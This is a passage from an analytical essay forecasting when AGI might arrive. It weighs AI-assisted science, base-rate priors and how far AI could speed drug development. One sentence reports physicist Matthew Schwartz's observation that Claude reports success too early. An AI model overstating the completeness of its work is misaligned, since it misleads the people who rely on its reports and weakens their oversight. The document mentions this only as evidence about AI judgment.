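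A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that he had used Claude extensively in that research. CNN reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had said Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

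How Claude found the pattern matters more to a forecaster than who found it first. If Claude found it independently, the result is evidence of ability even if Mestre deserves the credit, because an AGI has to match human researchers and Claude matched one in less than a day. If people steered the agents toward the right enzymes, the result is mainly evidence that Claude is a fast search tool. Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. But outside experts quoted by Scripps News call the finding early and incremental, so even if Anthropic's account is right, the result justifies only a small change to a forecast.

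### Correct but uninteresting

In *Vibe physics*, from March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described producing a physics paper with Claude in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. He found Claude fast and tireless, but sloppy enough that an expert had to check its work, and concluded that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet".

That summer Schwartz began looking for problems that suited Claude's strengths, an approach he describes in *Claude-shaped science* (2026). He built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and found that the same kinds of calculation turn up in many fields. NDTV Profit reports that this led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. The manuscripts include a model of the lives of forest trees, an analysis of 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages.

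The results were often correct but, at first, scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist told Schwartz that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz doesn't trust Claude to judge what is interesting, and says it also reports success too early. Chandrasekaran similarly leaves the scientist to choose the question and judge whether the answers matter.

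An AI's poor judgment of what matters is better evidence against early AGI than any unanswered question in physics. The ecologist could see that the finding was dull without a new measurement, but Claude missed this even though it could draw on far more ecological literature than any one person can read. The same weakness could matter in ordinary jobs, such as when an editor chooses between manuscripts or a manager decides which complaint to deal with first.

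However, Schwartz has a similar weakness. He can judge Claude's claims in his own field but admits he tends to simply agree with it in unfamiliar ones. He is an eminent scientist and a general intelligence, and he still needed an ecologist. Knowing what will interest ecologists may depend on years of conversations with them, most of which nobody wrote down. If so, Claude may lack experience more than ability, and a company could perhaps fix this by letting it work alongside specialists for a long time. But Claude would then need to learn on the job, which Legg also counts among AI's weaknesses.

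It is also hard to tell how fast AI's judgment is improving. Schwartz's output rose enormously between March and October, but he had switched to problems that suited Claude, and the number of manuscripts is weak evidence of whether they were worth writing. Benchmark results are mixed too. The best model in *TasteVal* chose quick experiments more efficiently than human experts, while the models in *TASTE* were only somewhat better than chance at judging research proposals.

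A forecaster might reasonably put the chance of such poor judgment in late 2026 at 75% if minimal AGI is coming by 2035, and at 90% if it isn't. That gives a Bayes factor of 0.83, which lowers a 30% forecast to 26%. The forecast shouldn't fall much further on this evidence, which is mostly one physicist's experience with one company's model.

### How the definition changes the answer

The typical person has never answered a great scientific question and couldn't say whether a new model of tree growth would interest ecologists, so an AI with the same failings could still be Legg's minimal AGI. They count against it only if they reflect weaknesses that would also affect everyday work.

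Under the expert panel's definition, AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, which should include many kinds of scientist. Choosing what to study is an important part of a scientist's work, so an AI that was bad at it probably wouldn't qualify. But an AI that couldn't solve quantum gravity still could, because the professionals can't solve it either.

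The argument from open questions is most relevant to Hassabis's strict definition, under which an AI must come up with something like general relativity. Even then, one such achievement would be enough. Einstein also had useful data. As Farmer points out, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than they could explain, and Einstein's theory accounted for the difference. A fair test of whether AI can do the same would use a question for which similar clues exist.

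If the best AI can't do an ordinary professional task, that is strong evidence that AGI doesn't exist yet. It is much weaker evidence against AGI arriving by 2035, because AI has nine years to improve.

### Failures that would justify later dates

A failure is good evidence for later AGI if people can already do the task, AI companies have tried hard to automate it, and AI has all the data it needs. The following would meet that standard:

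- AI remains unable to reproduce published research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores below 20% for leading models asked to replicate whole astrophysics papers. Those results are from 2025, and Claude has since reproduced results from one of Schwartz's papers in about 20 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. Suppose the best models still score below 20% at the end of 2027, and a forecaster had given this a 5% chance if minimal AGI arrives by 2035 and a 15% chance if it doesn't. A 30% forecast should then fall to 12.5%.
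- Experts find AI's choice of research questions as dull in 2028 as they did in 2026, even after models have spent months working with them.
- AI keeps producing theories of quantum gravity that fail checks a physicist can make at a desk, and can't find the flaws when asked to look for them.
- People keep finding important patterns in DNA data that large AI searches have already covered.
- AI goes several more years without inventing a major new method or concept, while human scientists continue to do so. This would count most heavily against Hassabis's strict version of AGI.

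## Must intelligence be understood before it can be built?

Physicists have looked for a quantum theory of gravity for about a century without finding one. Their failure is little evidence about what AI can do, but it suggests a second argument for expecting AGI to arrive late. Intelligence seems at least as deep a subject as gravity, and nobody has a good theory of it. If engineers need one before they can build AGI, and deep theories usually take generations, then a field that began in 1956 would have to be unusually fast to succeed by 2035.

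### The case for missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, makes a careful version of this argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). By AGI he means an AI that can figure out how to figure things out, and so change the world as much as humanity has. He expects the first one to combine major ideas about intelligence, comparable to probability or gradient descent (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors). He thinks a few exceptional thinkers produce such ideas, often in sequence, so adding engineers hardly speeds up the process. He also thinks we still lack some of the ideas, but doesn't know how many. He calls his forecast a guess. He puts the chance of AGI at 3–10% in the first 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45, with a median around 2075.

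Benson-Tilsen argues that even if nothing is blocking AGI, somebody still has to engineer it, just as somebody has to engineer a bridge to hold weight. Many people expect AGI soon because they see no remaining obstacle, or only one, such as memory. But adding some kind of memory doesn't mean adding the kind that AGI needs. Similarly, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but children learn through much richer play.

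In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi says an AGI must be able to form ideas for itself instead of copying them. Children, for example, work out largely on their own what a chair is, then attach the word to the idea. He thinks language models don't learn this way.

Demski, who gave roughly even odds of self-improving general intelligence by 2029, replied that AI companies had already changed their methods twice when the old ones ran into limits. In 2022 they began training models on human ratings of the models' answers, and in 2024 they began training them on problems with checkable answers. Researchers can also fix weaknesses one at a time, because they lose little when an attempt fails. They needn't fix every weakness themselves if AI becomes good enough at AI research to find the remaining fixes.

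Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks today's methods still lack something basic. After the Riemann proof, he complained that companies have billions of hours of driving data and still no fully autonomous car, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV quotes one reply, that a 17-year-old learner driver has had 17 years of training. That is true, but 17 years of waking life is only about 100,000 hours, so the gap in data is still very large. Another reply was that driverless cars already carry paying customers. Demski's debate includes a better reason to doubt that the gap is permanent. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers trained models on about as much language as a person learns from, and with some design changes the models became as competent as GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on far more.

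The proofs of 2026 count against part of this case. In 2025 both debaters agreed that language models did badly on novel work. When Demski asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model usually assumed what it was supposed to prove, and newer versions only made the mistake harder to spot. That no longer fairly describes the best models. But Benson-Tilsen's standard is forming new ideas, and the evidence that models can do this is weaker. Noam Brown of OpenAI said after the company's August results that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine, though Claude supplied important new steps. Anyone who held Benson-Tilsen's 2023 view should now expect AGI somewhat earlier, but needn't abandon the view.

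### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. In a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, TechSpot reported. The survey accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers, who found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

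The 76% may come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which subjects to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with bodies, and AAAI (2025) warns that self-selection may have biased those answers. Its chapter on the subject suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for a human-level robot, and identifies no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

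Since then, AI has become much better at long tasks, as measured by METR's time horizons, and that would be hard without better planning. Continual learning has improved less clearly, and Legg still listed it as a weakness in December 2025.

The survey also asked about scaling alone, which isn't strictly what companies have done. They added computing power and data, but they also trained models much more heavily on problems whose answers can be checked. Even if the 76% of respondents are right that scaling alone won't produce AGI, it could still arrive soon.

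Researchers' sense of how much is missing isn't very stable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys about a year apart.

### Technologies that came before their theories

Other technologies show that people don't always need to understand something before they build it.

| Technology | First success | Main theory | Order |
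|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | Thermodynamics, 1824 to about 1850 | Engine first, by more than a century |
| Vaccination | 1796 | Immunology, from the 1880s | Vaccine first, by almost a century |
| Fission bomb | 1945 | Nuclear fission, explained in 1939 | Theory first, by six years |
| Fusion power | Not yet commercial | Fusion in stars, explained by 1939 | Theory first, by 87 years so far |

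Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines long before Sadi Carnot worked out how much work heat can do. Earlier experimenters had shown that air pressure could move a piston, but Newcomen didn't need Carnot's theory, because he could sell an inefficient engine and leave others to improve it. When Edward Jenner used cowpox to protect people against smallpox, nobody knew about viruses or antibodies. He didn't have to design a vaccine, because the cowpox virus and an immune system that responded to it already existed.

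The builders of the fission bomb couldn't have worked this way. A piece of uranium below the critical mass doesn't explode even weakly. Without a theory, nobody would have had a reason to spend a fortune separating the rare type of uranium the bomb needed.

Fusion shows that a good theory may not be enough to build a technology. Physicists know why hydrogen nuclei fuse, but engineers still have to confine a gas at more than 100 million degrees and do it cheaply. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to the target, though far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid.

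Modern AI has mostly developed like the steam engine, through trial and error. A weak language model is already useful, so companies can sell it and use the money to build a better one. They can test many changes within days, and gradient descent finds billions of settings that no engineer could choose by hand. If a stronger AI is just a better version of a weaker one, companies may reach AGI without a theory of intelligence. If AGI depends on an unusual combination of parts that does nothing until it is complete, as the atomic bomb did, trial and error could fail for a long time.

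Much about modern AI remains unexplained. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as they add computing power, but they can't fully explain this pattern or use it to predict which skills the model will gain. Nobody fully understands why huge networks learn general rules when they could memorize much of their training data, or how a trained network does most of what it does. Without a theory that explains these things, nobody can show that current methods will stop short of AGI. The lack of a theory is a reason to spread a forecast over more years, both earlier and later.

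Benson-Tilsen accepts that people can breed animals and train neural networks without understanding why it works. But he points out that breeders start with animals whose genes evolution has already optimized, while AI developers start with nothing comparable. If developers could recombine and mutate working copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner. This distinction is a good one, and it applies to Jenner as well as to breeders.

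However, AI developers do have a store of optimized material, because they train their models on most of what people have written. That writing contains the products of human thinking but not the machinery that produced them. Benson-Tilsen thinks models mostly learn what is in the data. But models have solved hundreds of open problems whose solutions weren't in the data, so they must have learned some of the machinery too, at least for mathematics.

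### A forecast from the age of the field

Even if building AGI doesn't require a theory, hard projects often take a long time. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to turn that observation into a probability. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who knew only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that AGI hadn't arrived. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

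The simplest approach uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this rule, if all n attempts so far have failed, the next has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Treating each year as an attempt, Davidson got a 20% chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

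Davidson therefore chose a much lower chance for the first year, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. Each failure then lowers the chance slightly:

chance of success next year = 1 / (300 + number of failed years)

After 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, so the chance of another failure is 369/370. If that year fails too, the next has a 370/371 chance of failure, and so on. When we multiply the chances for ten years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves 369/379. The chance of AGI within those ten years is

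1 − 369/379 = 2.6%

Davidson's own figure was 4.2%, because he was looking ahead 16 years from the end of 2020, after 64 failures. The same formula confirms his figure, since 1 − 363/379 is about 4.2%.

The chance of AGI assumed for the first year of research affects the forecast far more than the failures since then. Seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Somebody who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 therefore needs a reason to think the problem was extremely hard from the start, because the field's long record of failure can't be the main basis for that view.

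Davidson looked for a reasonable first-year chance in four reference classes:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He considers this the most relevant class. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but he adjusts for having picked successes. His estimates range from 1/300 to 1/50, with a lower bound of 1/3000.
- Other ambitious technologies that researchers were working on in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, we should expect an implausible number of revolutions every decade. This suggests a limit of 1/100, or perhaps 1/300.
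- Developments that transformed work and society. These are so rare that he puts the limit at 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians have solved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. This class has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least informative because building AGI probably isn't much like proving a theorem.

| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, forecast at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, if there is none by the end of 2026 |
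|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/170 (conjectures) | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson mostly asks how likely a field is to succeed within 50 or 100 years, then works backward to the first year, so it makes little difference whether he counts years or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, therefore goes too far in calling the approach useless on the grounds that a "first trial" has no sensible probability. But Davidson's numbers still depend heavily on judgment, and he says reasonable estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

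He also tested the idea that AGI needs many separate breakthroughs. Requiring 100 breakthroughs instead of one raises the forecast from 4.2% to 6.9%. He keeps the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25%, and because early success becomes almost impossible, more of that 25% falls in later decades. The calculation assumes we know only that at least one breakthrough is missing. If we knew that several were, as Benson-Tilsen suspects, the forecast should be lower.

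### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson's second version therefore counts each 1% increase in cumulative research effort as one attempt. He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for research, based on American data from 1930 to 2014, and estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, one year of AI research contains about as many attempts as 2.5 normal years.

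In the earlier formula, this makes the 64 years to 2020 count as 160 and the following 16 as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/499, or 8%, which matches Davidson's result. For the ten years from the end of 2026, it is 25/499, or 5%. If AI did much of the research and raised the total effort tenfold by 2036, those ten years would count as about 55 normal ones, and the chance would rise to about 10%.

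In the third version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. With Davidson's central assumptions, each tenfold increase counts for about 11 normal years. He estimated that there had been almost 18 tenfold increases between 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020, and expected between three and six more by 2036, depending on whether the largest run cost $100 million or $100 billion. This gave a 7% chance of AGI in the first case and 13% in the second. (The heading of his table for the second case mistakenly has $100 million as well.)

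His low-spending case was soon out of date. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. If the largest training run has grown a thousandfold since GPT-3 and grows another thousandfold by 2036, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is about 6%, more than twice the result from counting years.

Davidson raised his central computing-based estimate of the chance of AGI to 15% by adding guesses drawn from biology. Under one of them, AGI had an even chance of arriving by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. The largest runs have since passed that level without producing AGI.

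Benson-Tilsen's objection applies to both of these versions. He argues that rapid growth in computing makes AGI more likely only if all the other necessary inputs are growing too, and he thinks original work on the nature of intelligence has grown much less. Many new researchers are applying and varying existing ideas, so ten times as many researchers may not produce ten times as many new ideas.

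Davidson gave each of the three versions a 30% weight and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%. The combined chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1–18%) and 20% by 2100. He also calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

### What the solved conjectures do to the base rate

If each of 100 conjectures had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a year, we would expect about 0.3 solutions in six months. In six months of 2026, 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems were solved, more than 100 times as many. The same rate would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026.

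It would be a mistake to put the new rate, a 32% chance of success every six months, into Davidson's formula. The rate rose because AI became good at proving theorems, and there is no similar reason to think that AGI became 100 times easier to build. Using it would imply that an AGI project is more than 99.9% likely to succeed within ten years. Leaving out the conjectures would hardly change Davidson's forecast, since he considered them the least informative class and chose a lower first-year chance than they suggested.

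The jump is a better reason to distrust base rates when the way people work is changing. Mathematicians' record from 1992 to 2025 was a reasonable guide to what they would achieve by themselves in 2026, but a very bad guide to what they would achieve with AI. (They might have proved the Riemann hypothesis soon anyway. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a separate proof, written without AI, though Zvi reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.) AI research may be changing in a similar way. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing at twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI, the field's first 70 years may be a poor guide to its next ten.

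### When to set the base rate aside

Davidson deliberately ignored everything that AI systems can do. He intended his result as a starting point and says it isn't useful when better evidence is available. For example, the average time between iPhones isn't a useful way to predict the next release if Apple has announced the date. The same applies when we can measure how much of a project is finished and how fast the rest is going, or when the project would have obvious forerunners.

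By this standard, forecasters should mostly ignore the base rate for the Automated Coder, because they can measure how much coding AI does and how quickly that is growing. They have less reason to ignore it for stricter versions of AGI, because nobody knows what time horizon an AGI needs, and a missing idea might not show up in any trend.

Under Bayes' rule, the other evidence needs a Bayes factor of about 16 to raise the 2.6% to 30%. That isn't hard to justify, because the simple rule gives a 79% chance that AGI is more than a century away. If it were, we would hardly expect AI in 2026 to complete day-long programming tasks and prove famous theorems. Suppose such results had a 40% chance if AGI arrives by 2036 and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The Bayes factor would be 20, and the forecast would rise to 35%.

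A factor of 20 was too large for the mathematical proofs alone, but here it covers everything AI has achieved since 1956. A forecaster who was already at 30% before the proofs had presumably counted most of those achievements, so applying this factor too would count them twice.

Base rates are still useful for what the trends leave out. Suppose the trends would lead to AGI by 2036 except for one missing ability, such as learning continually from experience, which needs a new method. Demski counted two major changes of method in four years, and at that pace there would be five more by 2036. If each had a 1 in 4 chance of supplying the missing ability, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would do so. That falls to 23% if the chance for each is 1 in 20. Benson-Tilsen would probably put the chance for each change even lower, because both changes Demski counted relied on reinforcement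 learning, a decades-old idea.

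## How much can AI speed up a science that depends on experiments?

Drug trials take years, so we can't tell from the date of AGI when its discoveries will reach patients. Some AI leaders expect enormous progress in biology within a few years of AGI, even after considering the delays.

### The case for decades of progress in a few years

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) predicts that AI will let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" is developed. Amodei defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

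Amodei thinks forecasters should ask how much extra progress more intelligence brings when everything else stays the same, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". A laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow, for example, may gain nothing from another brilliant scientist. Progress can also stall because data is missing, a system is too chaotic to predict, an experiment is illegal, or something is physically impossible. Over longer periods, AI can get around some of these limits, such as by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test.

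Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Many also came from small projects that nobody thought promising. Amodei concludes that enough talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the current rate, 5 to 10 years would produce as many discoveries as we would otherwise get in 50 to 100 years.

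The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists recognized CRISPR as an immune system only after sequencing enough viruses to see that the DNA between its repeats was viral, and a genius in 1990 wouldn't have had those sequences. The same people may also keep succeeding because they have the best-equipped laboratories. But some of the delays were failures of judgment, as when other scientists gave little support to early work on mRNA vaccines. More intelligence would probably help a lot, though Amodei acknowledges that the factor of ten is a guess.

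Some people who study the long-term effects of AI argue more broadly that it will produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They first estimate how much more research effort this would take. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so on a common assumption in economics, going ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find, so effort has to grow by about 4% a year just to keep progress steady. At ten times the pace, it would have to grow by about 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives a total rise of about 620-fold.

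Human research effort can't grow that fast, but AI's might. According to this argument, once AI matches human researchers, cheaper computation and more chips could multiply its research effort by five each year, even if companies stopped training larger models. Over a decade, that growth would be almost ten million-fold, which would far exceed the requirement even if a shortage of laboratories raised it from 620-fold to 10,000-fold.

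This argument is about technology on average, so mathematics, software and simulation could supply the whole century of progress while medicine made none. Its proponents expect drug development to be one of the slower fields. The allowance for laboratories is also a guess. If a drug trial takes eight years, neither a 620-fold nor a ten million-fold increase in research effort will shorten it.

### Research keeps getting harder

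The 4% a year comes from work by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who compared research effort with the progress it produced. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) reports that research productivity across the American economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

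The economics writer Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, argues that AI removes several causes of this decline. Scientists now spend years reading before they reach the edge of their field, whereas AI can absorb the whole literature quickly. It can also combine methods from distant fields, as it has done in mathematics. Smith cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that the average researcher's ability fell by 37% to 53% as universities trained more researchers. Adding more copies of an AI avoids this problem because each copy is as good as the original.

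If we apply that estimate to the whole period since the 1930s, it explains about a factor of two of the 41-fold decline. The burden of reading may explain more of it. But some of the decline must come from the problems getting harder, and AI would face those problems too. Smith accepts that AI may eventually run into diminishing returns, and that it seems to be improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual work.

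Smith also expects AI to eliminate the wait for new theories. Max Planck took a couple of years to explain the radiation from hot objects after physicists had measured it, and James Watson and Francis Crick took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. These examples suggest that developing a theory was often faster than collecting the data. If collecting the data takes ten years and explaining it takes one, an AI that explains it instantly shortens the project from eleven years to ten.

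Several tools have each made one step of drug research much faster. DNA sequencing has improved a billion-fold and a method for making large numbers of chemicals has improved 800-fold, according to OpenAI's report. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. People in the industry call this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) spelled backward. The faster tools may still have helped, because a new drug now has to be better than all the good existing ones, and regulators ask for more evidence than in 1950. But the tools didn't speed up the steps that took most of the time and money.

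### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If the part that gets faster takes up a share p of the original time, and it becomes s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

OpenAI says a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to go from research to approval, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical phase, when people take the drug. If the total is 13.5 years, the midpoint, the earlier work takes 5.2 years, so p is 5.2/13.5, or 0.385. If AI makes that work instant, the p/s term disappears and the overall speedup is 1/0.615, or about 1.6. If AI makes it only ten times as fast, the overall speedup is already 1.5, so speeding up the early work further adds little.

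| Change | Years from research to approval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 1 |
| Earlier work ten times as fast | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| Earlier work instant | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Earlier work instant, trials 20% shorter | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Earlier work instant, trials half as long | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Earlier work instant, trials as fast as for COVID-19 vaccines (nine months) | 0.75 | 18 |

The 20% comes from an estimate, cited by OpenAI, that AI could cut clinical timelines by more than 20% through better trial design and faster patient recruitment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so approval itself isn't the main delay.

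Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, thinks AI could cut average drug development time from 12 years to about 8 within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. That would be a speedup of 1.5, close to the table's second and third rows.

### Faster drugs or more drugs

Amdahl's law gives the time for one drug. It doesn't limit how many drugs companies can develop at once, and Amodei's forecast relies heavily on doing many things in parallel.

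Of the drugs that enter human trials, 7.9% are eventually approved. If companies start trials of 100 drugs a year, they will get about 8 approvals a year. If AI gives them 1,000 equally good candidates a year and they test them all, they will get about 79, ten times as many, even though each drug still takes as long to get approved.

But if the extra candidates entered trials in 2030, most of the approvals wouldn't start until around 2038. Researchers also learn from failed trials, and a second generation of drugs based on those lessons would arrive around 2046. Researchers could therefore complete only one full round of learning from patients in a decade. Amodei's forecast depends on "a few tries", and he assumes that each could take about a year. So even with unlimited candidates, the disagreement about medicine is mostly over how short trials can get.

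Testing ten times as many drugs would also take about ten times as many volunteers, clinics and doctors. That is possible for common diseases but not for a disease with 2,000 patients. And the candidate drugs may be too similar to each other. The investor Bruce Booth, quoted by Hindustan Times, counts more than 100 drug programs against each of the eight most popular biological targets, and expects AI to make the crowding worse.

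### Fewer failures

If companies could tell in advance which drugs would work, they could get more than 12 times as many approvals from the same number of trials. This is probably the largest gain available without shortening any trial. Narasimhan hopes for a much smaller gain, with the success rate rising from 8% to 12%.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's figures for each stage. About 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, which mainly tests safety in 20 to 100 people. About 33% of those pass Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, and 25–30% of the drugs that pass Phase 2 also pass the large Phase 3 trials. So far AI-designed drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, but Bilodeau warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) that the advantage may not last in later phases. If the other rates stayed the same, raising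 the Phase 1 rate from 70% to 90% would increase approvals by less than a third, while doubling the Phase 2 rate would double approvals.

Improving Phase 2 is harder because it depends on knowing what causes the disease. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target in the body to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials fit their targets well. They fail because researchers chose the wrong target. Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey attributes around a quarter of mid- to late-stage failures to unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which current AI struggles to predict, according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It*.

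AI can sometimes choose which drugs to test better than an expert can. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two, and Google's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped. The result is impressive, but it comes from only five drugs and was reported by the company that built the system. Many drugs that work in cells also later fail in people.

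### Shorter trials, better instruments and robots

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a very large study can distinguish that from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so if a trial needs 900 patients to detect a drug's benefit, 100 would be enough for a drug that works three times as well. Regulators also have faster procedures for such drugs.

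But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. The COVID-19 vaccine trials finished quickly in part because so many volunteers were being exposed to the virus. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait for people in the comparison group to develop the disease, which may take years even if the drug works perfectly.

Better instruments could shorten that wait. If a blood test at six months reliably predicted who would have Alzheimer's ten years later, researchers could use the test result instead of waiting for the disease. Amodei thinks reliable markers of aging may be the most important thing missing from research on extending life. But to establish that a marker is reliable, researchers have to compare it with what eventually happens to patients. Stored samples from old studies could speed this up, but those studies may not have kept the samples that a completely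 new measurement needs.

Simulations could replace some experiments if they were accurate enough. Dattani and Trefethen's *Will AI solve medicine?* quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls that papers from the 2000s made several problems in protein design seem solved. Twenty years later, people are still working on all of them, and the available methods often do poorly on any given protein. Simulating a whole patient is much harder than protein design.

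Robotic laboratories can run some of the experiments that come before human trials. The laboratory company Ginkgo Bioworks connected its robots to an OpenAI system that suggested recipes for making a protein. The robots tested more than 36,000 combinations over six rounds, and the estimated cost per gram fell to 40% below the study's benchmark, according to Hindustan Times' *AI changing biology but it won't cure all diseases*. The task suits robots well because the mixtures are small and the result is a number. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, says automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals.

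Industry hasn't seen much benefit from AI in laboratory experiments yet. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences group, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in laboratory experiments, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. The published answers add up to less than 100%, so respondents may have had to choose one area, in which case more than 1% could have found AI useful in the laboratory.

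Even perfect robots would not shorten clinical trials. By Amdahl's law, they would mostly help by bringing the 5.2 years of work before trials closer to zero. They could help more in fields such as materials science, where there are no patients and a robot can run the decisive test.

### More ideas than scientists can test

The best evidence on whether AI has already moved the bottleneck comes from a study that Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published in September 2026. They analyzed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of 2,690 specialized scientific models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The surveyed researchers reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the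 study.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

If these researchers work 40 hours a week, saving seven hours lets them do the same work 1.2 times as fast. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced, which brings their speedup down to 1.15 or less. A biologist checking a prediction about a protein, for example, often has to run the experiment.

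Google sells the AI that the study is about, so it benefits if the reported savings are large. It has less reason to exaggerate the backlog, although Google DeepMind argues for more public spending on automated laboratories, which would help reduce the backlog. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. The answers are also the scientists' own estimates, and programmers have misjudged how much time AI saves them.

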